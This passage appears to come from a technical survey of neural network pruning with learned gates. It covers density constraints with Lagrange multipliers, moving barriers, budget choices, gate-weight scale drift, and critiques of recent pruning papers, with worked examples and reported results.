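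$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta\odot z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_g(\phi)\le\varepsilon_g\ \text{ for every group } g.$$

Here $d_g$ is the expected density of a group of gates, which can be one layer or the whole network, and $\varepsilon_g$ is the target density. With a penalty on density, training keeps trading accuracy for size, however small the network already is. A constraint avoids this because training minimizes only the loss while the density is at or below the target.

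The target is easier to interpret than the coefficient, since $\varepsilon = 0.5$ means keeping half the gates open. Training tends to shut a gate if its neuron lowers the loss by less than $\lambda$, and nobody knows in advance how many neurons that is. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with many different coefficients. The density stayed above 80% over several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$, then suddenly dropped below 40%. Someone who wanted half the gates open would have had to find a $\lambda$ in the narrow range where the density dropped.

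There may be no coefficient that gives the desired size. In an invented example, the lowest achievable loss is 0.10 with 100 neurons, 0.25 with 50 and 0.30 with 10. With a penalty of 0.002 per neuron, the totals are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.32, so the largest network has the lowest total. With a penalty of 0.003, they are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.33, so the smallest does. The best choice jumps from 100 neurons to 10 at a penalty of about 0.0022, and no penalty makes 50 the best choice. A limit of 50 neurons would select that network. A similar jump may explain the sudden drop on TinyImageNet, though the experiment doesn't show the cause.

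Searching for the coefficient is slow because each guess takes a full training run. On a small fully connected network, Gallego-Posada and colleagues repeatedly halved the search range and needed at least six complete runs to get within one percentage point of 50% density, even though they had chosen a starting range that contained the answer. Setting a separate density for each layer of a ResNet-50 would mean tuning 48 coefficients together. Coefficients also don't carry over between papers. Louizos and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of training examples, while Gallego-Posada and colleagues divide it by the number of parameters, and the two numbers can differ by several orders of magnitude.

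### Letting training adjust the price

To enforce the limit, Gallego-Posada and colleagues use a Lagrangian, a standard tool for optimization under constraints:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta\odot z)\big]+\sum_g\lambda_g\big(d_g(\phi)-\varepsilon_g\big),\qquad \lambda_g\ge 0.$$

Each $\lambda_g$ is again a price, now called a multiplier, but it changes during training. At every step, the weights and gates move down the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, while the multiplier moves up it:

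$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_g+\eta\,(d_g-\varepsilon_g)\big).$$

The multiplier's gradient is the amount by which the density exceeds the target, so the update takes almost no computation. The multiplier starts at zero, so the network's size doesn't affect training at first. The multiplier then grows as long as the density is above the target, until closing gates matters more than lowering the loss.

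This creates a problem when the density reaches the target, because the multiplier is then near its peak. It has added up all the earlier violations and continues to push gates shut. Gallego-Posada's team therefore resets it to zero as soon as the constraint holds. The table follows both versions with invented numbers, a target of 50% and $\eta = 1$. (The density changes far more per step here than in real training.)

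| Step | Density, no reset | Multiplier after the step | Density, with reset | Multiplier after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.40 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.80 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.10 | 80% | 1.10 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.20 | 60% | 1.20 |
| 5 | 45% | 1.15 | 45% | 0 |
| 6 | 35% | 1.00 | 47% | 0 |
| 7 | 28% | 0.78 | 51% | 0.01 |

Without the reset, the network has already lost far more neurons than the user asked for, and even if the density stayed at 28%, the multiplier would need four more steps to reach zero. With the reset, training can go back to reducing only the loss from step 5. Gates may then reopen and push the density slightly over the limit, as in step 7, but the multiplier immediately starts rising again. Gallego-Posada and colleagues also found that, without resets, the density of a small convolutional network on MNIST fell well below its 30% target.

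Neither version is certain to settle. In the example with 100, 50 and 10 neurons, a rising and falling penalty could swing the network between 100 and 10 neurons forever. Gallego-Posada's team acknowledges this risk, but the densities in its experiments stabilized quickly. One likely reason is that gradient descent changes the gates gradually instead of jumping to the best network for each new penalty.

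On the fully connected MNIST network that Louizos and his co-authors pruned, limiting the density gave much the same result as their penalty. The penalty had left 219 input pixels, and 214 and 100 neurons in the two hidden layers. That is a density of 33% if each gate counts in proportion to its number of outgoing weights. With the limit set to 33%, training left 198, 233 and 100. The lowest validation error was 1.36%, compared with 1.4% for the penalty, but the error at the end of training averaged 1.77%. The limit gave control over the network's size but no clear gain in accuracy.

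### Results on ImageNet

ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test. Gallego-Posada and colleagues got gated residual networks to work on ImageNet after making two changes to how the gates train. They compared a single limit for the whole network, a separate limit for each layer, and magnitude pruning, which removes the filters with the smallest weights from each layer of a trained network. The table gives the lowest validation error, with the share of arithmetic operations left in brackets. The unpruned network's error was 23.90%.

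| Target density | One limit for the network | One limit per layer | Magnitude pruning, 20 epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24.68% (91.6%) | 24.97% (86.0%) | 24.68% (85.0%) |
| 70% | 25.53% (76.5%) | 26.98% (58.6%) | 26.14% (59.9%) |
| 50% | 27.51% (58.0%) | 27.89% (38.3%) | 29.16% (39.8%) |
| 30% | 29.65% (42.1%) | 31.71% (23.7%) | 34.74% (24.8%) |

The control worked well. With one limit for the network and a 50% target, the density was 50.18%. The largest miss was with separate limits, where a 30% target gave a density of 31.44%.

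At 50%, the single limit gives an error of 27.51%, against 29.16% for magnitude pruning, but its network also performs almost 1.5 times as many operations. Separate limits for each layer allow a fairer comparison, because magnitude pruning also removes the same share from every layer. With separate limits, learned gates give a lower error than magnitude pruning at 50% and 30%, but a higher one at 90% and 70%. Learning which filters to keep seems to help mainly when many must be removed.

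Magnitude pruning also depends heavily on fine-tuning. After it removed half the filters, and before fine-tuning, the error was 99.75%, barely better than guessing. The gated networks needed no fine-tuning because their weights had adapted to the closing gates during training.

### A barrier that moves

An earlier method, the budget-aware regularization of Lemaire and colleagues, uses a penalty that depends on how close the network is to its limit. The limit applies to the activation volume $V$, the total size of all the channels that the surviving filters produce. The standard way to enforce a limit $b$ is to add a barrier term, $-(1/t)\log(b-V)$, to the loss, where $t$ controls how sharp the barrier is. This term grows without bound as $V$ approaches $b$, so it works only if $V$ starts below $b$. A gated network would therefore have to start with most of its gates shut, and filters that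 are almost always off receive little gradient and learn slowly.

Lemaire and colleagues therefore start with the full network and lower the limit during training. Their extra loss term is $\lambda\,L_S\,f(V,a,b)$, with

$$f(V,a,b)=\begin{cases}0 & V\le a\\[4pt] \dfrac{(V-a)^2}{(b-V)(b-a)} & a<V<b\\[8pt] \infty & V\ge b.\end{cases}$$

The upper margin $b$ moves from the full volume to the final budget, while the lower margin $a$ stays just below the final budget. $V$ is the volume the network would have if it were pruned at that moment. The gradient comes from $L_S$, the expected volume under the random gates, because $V$ changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. The factor $f$ only scales this gradient.

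Suppose the full volume is 1 and the final budget is 0.25. Halfway through training, $b$ is 0.625. The factor $f$ is then about 0.02 at a volume of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.5, 13 at 0.6 and 73 at 0.62. The penalty is therefore small for a network that is shrinking on schedule, but it rises rapidly for one that falls behind.

The limit falls slowly at first because it isn't yet clear which filters will matter, then quickly, then slowly again near the end because the remaining choices are harder. When Lemaire and colleagues lowered the limit at a constant rate instead, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 lost 0.87 points of accuracy at half its volume and 0.92 at a sixteenth.

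With the full method, that network reached 92.70% accuracy at half the volume and 91.62% at a sixteenth, both above the unpruned network's 90.90%. Lemaire's team attributes this to less overfitting. But the pruned networks trained for 130 epochs and the unpruned one for only 90. The pruned networks also learned from the unpruned network's outputs (knowledge distillation), which added 1.37 percentage points at half volume. The unpruned network's accuracy was also low for this dataset, since the VGG-16 that Li and colleagues started from had 93.25%. The results therefore show that the network stayed accurate after severe pruning, but they're weak evidence that pruning improved it.

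Gallego-Posada and colleagues object that this is still a penalty method, so someone has to choose $\lambda$ and the shape of the barrier. The formula does require these choices, but the method seems to have needed little tuning in practice, because Lemaire and colleagues used $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ in all their experiments, on four datasets and at four budgets. However, their two architectures had roughly the same volume, and $L_S$ measures absolute volume, so a much smaller or larger network would probably need a different coefficient.

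Tiwari and colleagues add that the method is unstable at very small budgets, where it has to force at least one channel to stay open in certain layers so that signal can get through. When both methods cut a ResNet-50 to 6.25% of its volume on CIFAR-100, ChipNet reached 54.7% accuracy and budget-aware regularization reached 42.9%. But ChipNet's network kept 14.5% of the parameters, while the other kept 3.7%. On CIFAR-10, where the parameter counts were closer, budget-aware regularization was slightly more accurate, at 84.0% compared with 83.6%.

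### What the budget counts

ChipNet can work with any of four budgets: channels, activation volume, parameters or operations. Let $n_j$ be the number of open channels in layer $j$, $A_j$ the number of positions in its output grid, and $K_j$ the number of positions in its filters (9 for a 3 × 3 filter). The table shows the quantity that each budget sums over the layers, leaving out a few small terms. It also shows how much of the budget closing one filter frees, for two made-up but typical filters. The early filter has 64 input channels and a 32 × 32 output grid, and the next layer has 128 filters on a 16 × 16 grid. The late filter has 512 input channels and a 2 × 2 output grid, and the next layer has 512 filters on a grid of the same size.

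| Budget | Sum over layers | Freed by the early filter | Freed by the late filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | $n_j$ | 1 | 1 |
| Activation volume | $A_j n_j$ | 1,024 | 4 |
| Parameters | $K_j n_j n_{j-1}$ | 1,728 | 9,216 |
| Operations | $A_j K_j n_j n_{j-1}$ | 884,736 | 36,864 |

A budget on parameters therefore favours closing late filters, while a budget on volume or operations favours closing early ones. A budget on channels counts every filter equally, so the choice of which to close depends only on the loss.

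Tiwari and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 to 12.5% of its channels in one case and 12.5% of its volume in the other:

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy | Parameters left | Operations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (93.3% unpruned) | Channels | 92.8% | 4.5% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Volume | 91.0% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (73.0% unpruned) | Channels | 71.1% | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Volume | 65.5% | 22.5% | 9.0% |

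The channel budget gives higher accuracy, but its CIFAR-10 network does more than three times as many operations as the volume budget's. On CIFAR-100, the volume budget left three times as many parameters as the channel budget, yet accuracy was lower. On a wide residual network, each budget gave the best accuracy when the team compared networks by the quantity that budget limits. Lemaire and colleagues found this too, although budgeting operations instead of volume helped only slightly when they compared networks by operations. It therefore makes sense to budget whatever is scarce on the device, whether memory for activations, storage for weights or computing time.

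Limiting the fraction of neurons kept can leave a smaller fraction of the weights, because the matrix between two pruned layers shrinks along both dimensions. Gallego-Posada and colleagues call this double sparsification. With a limit of 30% on each layer's inputs, their MNIST network kept 243 pixels and had 89 and 29 neurons in its two hidden layers, which left 24,498 of 266,200 weights, or 9%. Similarly, the ResNet-50 with a density of 50.18% kept only 42.47% of its parameters.

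### One limit for the network or one for each layer

The two versions of the half-density ResNet-50 had almost the same number of parameters, 42.5% of the original with a single limit and 43.2% with separate limits. But the single-limit version performed 58% of the original operations, compared with 38% for the other. Separate limits thin every layer equally, while under a single limit the amount cut from each layer is learned during training. The single limit probably cut mostly in late layers, where removing a filter saves a lot of storage but little arithmetic, because the filter has many weights but is applied over a small grid.

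A single limit for the whole network usually gives better accuracy than a separate limit for each layer, because some layers can lose more than others. At 20% sparsity, Huang and colleagues found that requiring the same share in every layer of LLaMA-7B lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.48 points. The drop was 1.09 points for DeepSeekMoE-16B, whose layers contain many small subnetworks called experts. Each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Requiring the same share from every expert lowered accuracy by 1.97 points, presumably because some experts are used far more than others. Still, equal layers can run faster on real hardware, and *MaskPrune* (2025) learns masks that give every layer of a language model the same structure.

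Song, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *StructPrune*, use a multiplier to divide a network-wide budget among the layers. Their method works on language models that have already been trained, and it calculates the multiplier directly instead of adjusting it step by step. Each of the $L$ layers has a share $r_l$ and an importance score $I_l$. The problem is

$$\min_r\ \sum_l -\beta_l\log r_l\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_l r_l=\bar r L,\qquad \beta_l=e^{-I_l/T},$$

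where $\bar r$ is the average share and the temperature $T$ controls how unequal the layers may be. Adding the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $r_l=\beta_l/\lambda$. All layers have the same $\lambda$, and the constraint fixes its value at $\sum_l\beta_l/(\bar rL)$. Hence

$$r_l=\bar r L\,\frac{e^{-I_l/T}}{\sum_j e^{-I_j/T}}.$$

With three layers of importance 1, 2 and 3, $T=1$ and $\bar r=0.5$, the shares $r_l$ are 99.8%, 36.7% and 13.5%. In the derivation, $r_l$ is the share of neurons that a layer keeps, which would mean keeping almost all of the least important layer and little of the most important one. The pruning algorithm instead removes the share $r_l$. This makes more sense, but the derivation doesn't support it, so the rule is best seen as a heuristic. The algorithm also caps each share at 95% without redistributing the excess, so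 in this example it would remove 48.4% on average instead of 50%.

In their own measurements, Song and colleagues' method has higher perplexity than the two methods they compare it with, although they write that it has lower perplexity. On OPT-125M, a small language model, their best version had a perplexity of 46 on the WikiText-2 test at 20% sparsity, compared with 30 and 34 for the other two. At 30% sparsity it had 73, compared with 34 and 45. The method does save memory, because it prunes one layer at a time. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it needed 0.10 gigabytes of GPU memory, while the other methods needed about 2.5.

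### Budgeted masks in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly target language models, where retraining all the weights is expensive. The mask that Huang and colleagues train has only about 350,000 entries for a seven-billion-parameter model. To control its density, they add two terms to the loss:

$$\lambda_1(\bar s-\rho)+\lambda_2(\bar s-\rho)^2,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of scores that measure how far each unit counts as kept, and $\rho$ is the target. Both coefficients rise by gradient ascent. Unlike the limit of Gallego-Posada's team, this is a target in both directions, so $\lambda_1$ can become negative and reopen gates if too few are left. The gradient for $\lambda_2$ is the squared error, which is never negative, so $\lambda_2$ can only grow. *ConSA* (2026), which applies the same two terms to attention, explains that the linear term pushes the density towards the target, while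 the quadratic one punishes large errors and keeps training stable.

The scores also become closer to all-or-nothing during training, because the threshold for counting a gate as a whole neuron falls. The threshold starts at 1, so a gate of 0.5 counts as half a neuron. Once it has dropped to 0.1, say, the same gate counts as a whole neuron, and a neuron must be almost completely off to save any of the budget. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the final mask meets the budget exactly. In their experiments it came within 1%.

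The target can also move during training, much like the barrier of Lemaire's team. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which learns masks for attention, raises the sparsity target from zero to its final value, usually over more than half of the training steps. This avoids a large constraint violation at the start, which would make a multiplier build up and overshoot.

*GRASPrune* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) drops the multiplier. At every step, it sorts all the units by score and keeps them from the top down until the next one would exceed the budget. The model runs with this binary mask, and the straight-through estimator updates the scores. The mask therefore never exceeds the budget during training and doesn't need rounding at the end. Sorting takes about 0.1% of the training time.

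The units differ greatly in size. One attention head in LLaMA-2-7B has as many weights as about 171 neurons. When Wang and colleagues ranked units by score per weight while keeping 80% of the parameters, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.47 to 9.37 and average benchmark accuracy fell from 61.4% to 55.3%. The scores had been learned under a rule that ignored size when ranking, and dividing by size afterwards favoured neurons over heads. Ranking by score per weight might still work if the scores were trained with that ranking, which they didn't try. They also note that counting parameters may not suit every device.

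*LaPrune* (2026) keeps the mask soft but holds its sum at the budget, with an error of about $10^{-7}$. A separate setting controls how close the gates are to 0 or 1 by fixing the average of their squares. For example, 300 gates at 0.5 have the same sum as 150 open gates and 150 closed ones, but their squares add up to 75 instead of 150. Raising this setting pushes the gates toward 0 or 1 without changing the budget, so the two goals don't compete as they do in ChipNet's loss.

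## How gates and weights act on each other during training

A budget limits how many gates stay open while the weights behind the gates are training. If a gate shrinks, its neuron's weights can grow and cancel the effect, and if it closes, those weights stop learning. Both processes influence which neurons survive.

### How weights can cancel a gate

Let a neuron have gate $s$ and weights $\theta$, so that the network uses $w = s\theta$. The chain rule gives

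$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\Big\langle\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},\,\theta\Big\rangle,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Multiplying the first equation by $s$ and substituting the second gives

$$s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\Big\langle\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta},\,\theta\Big\rangle.$$

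Once the weights have settled, their gradient is zero, so the right-hand side is zero too. The gradient of the loss with respect to an open gate is then also zero, however important the neuron is, because the gate's gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the gate, not of removing the neuron.

If training adds a penalty $cs$ on the gate $s$, the penalty pushes the gate down slightly, the loss rises, and the next updates enlarge $\theta$ until $s\theta$ returns to its previous value. A gate can fall from 1 to 0.01 this way while the weights grow a hundredfold. The network still computes the same function, but a rule that deletes every neuron with a gate below 0.02 would remove this neuron even though it contributes as much as before.

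The drift can be slow. For gradient descent with very small steps, the equations above imply

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(s^2-\|\theta\|^2\big)=-2cs.$$

Without a penalty, the difference stays constant, which Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) also prove in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*. A penalty makes it fall, so scale moves from the gate to the weights. Suppose $s$ and $\|\theta\|$ both start at 1, the loss holds their product at 1, and $c = 0.1$. With a learning rate of 0.001, the gate takes about 28,000 steps to fall to 0.5, but 3.3 million to fall to 0.1. A gate's final size can therefore depend on how long training ran as well as on how useful the neuron is.

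### Ways to stop the drift

One remedy is to sample gates that are either 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron should contribute exactly 1 to the output, and the loss is the squared error. A fixed gate of 0.5 with a weight of 2 gives no error. But if the gate is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 raises the average error from 0.5 to 1. The protection is weaker when many neurons contribute to the same sum, because larger weights can then restore the average and leave only some noise. Hard concrete gates can take values in between, but their penalty depends on how often a gate is nonzero, not how large it is, so a gate can have a low penalty only if it is exactly 0 much of the time.

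Another remedy is weight decay, a penalty on squared size, applied to both the gate and the weights:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(s^2+\|\theta\|^2\big).$$

With $s = 1$ and $\|\theta\| = 1$, the penalty is $\lambda$. With $s = 0.1$ and $\|\theta\| = 10$, the network is the same but the penalty is about $50\lambda$. The penalty is smallest when $s = \|\theta\|$, where it equals $\lambda\|w\|$. This is the group lasso penalty, which can push a whole group of weights to exactly zero. Kolb and colleagues prove that the gated problem and the group lasso problem have the same local minima, and that any imbalance between gate and weights shrinks exponentially. When they pruned filters from VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the method kept more accuracy at a given sparsity than magnitude pruning or network slimming did. Giving each filter two or three gates instead of one usually worked better.

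But a neuron's outgoing weights can compensate as well. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a network of linear layers in which only every second layer is penalized. Dividing the penalized weights by 10 and multiplying the others by 10 cuts the penalty to a tenth without changing the output or removing anything.

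Batch normalization rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by a learned factor. *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses this factor as the gate. Growing the weights before the normalization can't make up for a smaller factor, because the normalization cancels the growth. For the same reason, a gate placed before the normalization would have no effect unless it were exactly 0. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network with 70% of its channels removed had an error of 6.20% after fine-tuning, compared with 6.34% before pruning.

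This doesn't deal with the next layer's weights. Ye and colleagues recommend normalizing the next layer too, so that the overall scale of one layer's factors doesn't affect the others. However, the penalty on a single channel can still shrink without changing what the network computes. If the channel's factor and added constant halve while the next layer's weights on it double, the next layer computes exactly the same sums before normalizing them. As *PruneNet* (2020) points out, normalizing the next layer also creates a second way for the penalty to shrink, because multiplying all the factors and constants of a layer by the same number then leaves the loss unchanged. *PruneNet* therefore starts from a trained network and freezes the convolutional weights while it trains the factors.

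### When a closed gate can open again

At $s = 0$, the gradient for $\theta$ is zero, so the neuron's weights stop learning from the data, but the gate's gradient, $\langle\partial L/\partial w, \theta\rangle$, can still be nonzero. If the training rule passes this gradient on, as the straight-through estimator does, the gate can reopen.

A neuron that has been switched off becomes less likely to recover with time. The rest of the network keeps adapting to its absence, while its weights still fit the earlier network. Weight decay may also keep shrinking those weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, they lose about 63% of their size in 20,000 steps, and the gate's gradient shrinks in proportion. Kolb and colleagues prove that if the gate and the weights all reach zero, they stay there. When a neuron has several gates, two gates at zero are enough to cut off every gradient,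 because each factor's gradient contains the product of the others.

A weight can also get stuck near zero without reaching it. *Mask in the Mirror* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2024) analyses networks in which each individual weight is a product $mw$. If $m$ and $w$ start at the same size, the product changes at a speed proportional to its size, so it slows down as it approaches zero and can't change sign, at least with very small steps. Starting with $m^2 - w^2 = 1$ avoids both problems. The theory doesn't extend to a gate shared by all of a neuron's weights.

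### Neurons that fall silent on their own

Ordinary training can also switch neurons off. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with 0. If a neuron's sum is negative for every training example, its output is always 0 and its weights get no gradient from the loss. A gate on its output would get none either, so any penalty on open gates would close it unopposed. Unlike an ordinary closed gate, it would have no gradient that could reopen it. The neuron can become active again only if earlier layers change its inputs.

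Removing such a neuron leaves the output on the training data unchanged, though the neuron might respond to other inputs. A silent neuron can still have a large scaling factor. After batch normalization, a channel's values roughly follow a bell curve with the learned factor as its standard deviation and the added constant as its mean. With a factor of 1 and a constant of −3, only about 0.1% of the values are positive, so ReLU sets almost all of them to 0. Network slimming would keep this channel because its factor is large. *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks* (2020) takes ReLU into account and prunes it.

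A neuron with a constant output is almost as easy to remove. When a channel's factor reaches 0, the channel outputs only its constant, which Ye and colleagues fold into the next layer before deleting the channel. This leaves the network's output unchanged, except for errors where a convolution pads the borders of the image.

A high pruning rate may partly reflect neurons that training had already made useless. Counting the silent neurons in the same network trained without gates would show how many such neurons there are.

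### Making gates work in residual networks

Gallego-Posada and colleagues got hard concrete gates to work in residual networks after others had failed. In 2019, Gale, Elsen and Hooker had run hundreds of experiments with these gates on ResNet-50, but their networks either kept their accuracy and lost no weights, or became sparse and did no better than guessing.

Part of the problem was that the gates hardly moved. Gallego-Posada's team trained a wide residual network with a target density of 70% in each layer. At the original learning rate of 0.1, the gates stayed close together at intermediate values. Gates at such values can satisfy the constraint without removing any neurons. If every gate is open with probability 0.7, the expected density is 70%, but the median of each gate is about 0.19, so the final network keeps every neuron at about a fifth of its strength. When the team raised the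 gates' learning rate to 6, sixty times the rate for the weights, the gates moved toward 0 and 1.

The choice of optimizer may explain why the smaller MNIST networks didn't need this. The team trained those with Adam, which adjusts each parameter's steps to the typical size of its gradient, so even small gradients move the gates. It trained the wide residual networks with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't make this adjustment. Normalization may also contribute, since in a wide residual network it follows the gated convolution and largely cancels any nonzero gate value, so the loss produces only small gradients for the gates. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

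The other problem was weight decay. In the original method, the penalty on each weight is its square multiplied by the probability that its gate is open. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking the weight or by closing the gate, and closing the gate lowers it most for the neurons with the largest weights. This led to too much pruning, with about 60% of the gates in the first layer closing when the target was 30%. Gallego-Posada's team kept the penalty but blocked its gradient from reaching the gates, so that weight decay shrinks only the weights and the density constraint controls how many gates close. With this change, about 30% of the gates closed.

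Kolb and colleagues do the opposite, applying weight decay to the gates to remove neurons. The two choices are compatible because the methods control network size differently. With a group lasso, the strength of the decay determines how many neurons remain. When a density limit is meant to set that number, decay on the gates adds a second, uncontrolled source of pruning.

### Pruning as a game

Shah and Khan (2025), in *Pruning as a Game*, treat each neuron as a player that chooses its own gate $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The player's payoff, or utility, is

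$$U_i=\alpha s_i\langle\nabla_{\theta_i}L,\theta_i\rangle-\beta\|\theta_i\|^2s_i^2-\gamma s_i-\kappa s_i\sum_{j\ne i}s_j\langle\theta_i,\theta_j\rangle.$$

The first term is meant to reward a neuron for reducing the loss. The next two are an L2 cost, which grows with the square of the gate, and an L1 cost, which grows in proportion to it. The last is a cost for having weights similar to those of other neurons. If everything else stays fixed, the gate with the highest utility, called the best response, is

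$$s_i^*=\frac{\alpha\langle\nabla_{\theta_i}L,\theta_i\rangle-\gamma-\kappa\sum_{j\ne i}s_j\langle\theta_i,\theta_j\rangle}{2\beta\|\theta_i\|^2},$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. If the benefit is 0.3, $\gamma$ is 0.1, the denominator is 0.4 and there is no overlap, the best response is 0.5. If overlap with other neurons adds a cost of 0.25, the numerator becomes negative and the best response is 0. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every player is already at its best response, and a neuron whose gate is 0 there counts as pruned.

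The algorithm starts with all gates at 1. It then alternates between a gradient step that changes the weights to lower the loss and a step that changes each neuron's gate to raise that neuron's utility. After training, it removes the neurons whose gates are below 0.01.

Shah and Khan tested it on MNIST with hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons, training for 20 epochs. Mild costs closed no gates, so they raised them:

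| Run | L2 cost $\beta$ | L1 cost $\gamma$ | Test accuracy | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high L2 | 0.1 | 0 | 96.64% | 100% |
| Extreme L2 | 0.5 | 0 | 91.15% | 4.82% |
| Strong L1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 89.57% | 1.69% |
| Combined | 0.05 | 0.05 | 91.54% | 1.95% |

The combined run kept 15 of 768 neurons, but the benefit term has the wrong sign. If opening a gate further would lower the loss, $\partial L/\partial s_i$ is negative, and by the identity derived earlier, so is $\langle\nabla_{\theta_i}L,\theta_i\rangle$. The neuron then gets a negative benefit, which pushes its gate towards 0, while a neuron that raises the loss gets a positive benefit. The same sign appears in the utility, the best response and the update rule, so it is probably not a misprint in one formula. With a minus sign in front of the benefit term, the method would essentially be gradient descent on the loss plus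 a penalty, like the penalty methods described earlier.

The equilibrium argument would still fail with the sign corrected, because once the weights have settled, the benefit is zero for any open gate and the remaining penalties push the gate down. Without the overlap term, and with $\gamma$ above zero, the weights and gates can all stop moving only when every gate is 0, so any neurons that remain do so because training ended before their gates reached 0.

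The strong L1 run fits this explanation. Its gates had a learning rate of 0.001, so the L1 cost lowered each gate by 0.0001 per update. With one update per batch of 128 images, the 20 epochs had about 9,380 updates. The L1 cost alone would lower every gate from 1 to about 0.06, whatever its neuron did. The small L2 cost and the benefit term account for the rest of the change.

That run also contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that L1 penalties rarely close gates completely and that L2 penalties are essential. The strong L1 run removed 98.31% of the neurons, more than any other, while the run with $\beta = 0.1$ and no L1 penalty removed none. The claim also conflicts with theory, because the push from an L2 penalty fades as the gate approaches 0, while the push from an L1 penalty stays constant and can close the gate completely.

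Shah and Khan also found that the gates in the sparse runs clustered near 0 and 1. They take this as a sign of equilibrium, on the grounds that values in between would be unstable. But their formula allows a stable best response of 0.5, as in the example above. It is also unclear whether the neurons competed, because Shah and Khan suggest setting the overlap cost $\kappa$ to zero for simplicity and list no value for it among the settings.

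The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a linear classifier with no hidden neurons reaches about 92% on MNIST. The paper also does not make clear whether accuracy was measured after the pruned neurons were deleted. A neuron with a gate of 0.009 can still contribute a lot if its weights have grown, so deleting it could change the accuracy.

### Pruning as evolution

A month later, the same authors argued against relying on equilibrium at all. Neurons have no view of the whole network and can't work out a best response, Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, point out. Training is also noisy, and small early differences can lead to quite different networks. They therefore model neurons as populations that grow or shrink. Each neuron has a mass $p_i$, which multiplies its weights like a gate but can exceed 1. The update is

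$$p_i\leftarrow p_i+\eta\,p_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi),\qquad \phi_i=\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\Big|-\lambda p_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the neuron's fitness and $\bar\phi$ is the average fitness, weighted by mass. Neurons with above-average fitness grow and the others shrink. A mass that reaches 0 stays there. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology.

Taking the absolute value removes the sign error, but it gives a neuron that raises the loss the same credit as one that lowers it by the same amount. The scale problem also remains, because once the weights have settled, $\partial L/\partial p_i$ is zero for every neuron with positive mass, however important it is. Fitness then differs between neurons only through $-\lambda p_i$, which favours small masses over large ones and so works against extinction.

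Shah and Khan used the same MNIST architecture and trained it for 20 epochs. No mass fell below 0.6, so no neuron died out. They then removed the neurons with the lowest masses, without fine-tuning. They compared the replicator rule with a version that adds "mutation", a small pull towards a fixed value:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy, replicator | Accuracy, with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.08% | 98.08% |
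| 35% | 95.51% | 95.48% |
| 40% | 92.89% | 92.61% |
| 45% | 92.17% | 92.35% |
| 50% | 88.25% | 88.57% |

The settings made extinction impossible. The learning rate for the masses was 0.0005, and Shah and Khan capped the selection signal at 0.10, so a mass could shrink by at most 0.005% per update. After about 9,380 updates, the lowest possible mass is about 0.63. Reaching 0.01 would take nearly 200 epochs. The 35% of neurons with the lowest masses were all below 0.6313, so close to this minimum that their masses barely distinguish between them. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that selection produced a well-ordered ranking of the neurons. The paper doesn't include a comparison with removing neurons at random, which would test that conclusion.

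A third rule, "normalized growth", gave exactly the same results as the replicator rule. The two formulas are algebraically identical, though Shah and Khan attribute the matching results to their training conditions. Mutation changed the result by only 0.3 points at 50%, which could easily be chance, since each rule was run only once.

### When to prune

If useful neurons take time to develop, training the full network for a while before closing many gates should help. The evidence mostly supports this, though much of it concerns single weights. Jacobs and Burkholz show that when each weight is a product $mw$ with weight decay on both factors, the effect of the decay changes during training. With a suitable start, it first resembles an L2 penalty, which shrinks large weights but removes few. Later it resembles an L1 penalty, which drives small weights to zero. Their method, PILoT, raises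 the decay during the first half of training as long as accuracy is improving and the network is still too dense, then lowers it.

On ImageNet, an unpruned ResNet-50 had 77.01% accuracy. An earlier method with constant decay, called spred, reached 72.64% after removing 79% of the weights, while PILoT reached 75.62% after removing 80%. Starting spred from a fully trained network raised its accuracy to 75.5% at 80% sparsity. Neither comparison isolates the effect of timing, because PILoT also starts from different values of $m$ and $w$, and the pretrained network had more training in total. STR, which learns a threshold for removing weights, did better than all of them at this level, with 76.19%. PILoT did better than STR only at higher sparsity. With 95% of the weights removed, PILoT reached 71.3% and STR reached 70.4%.

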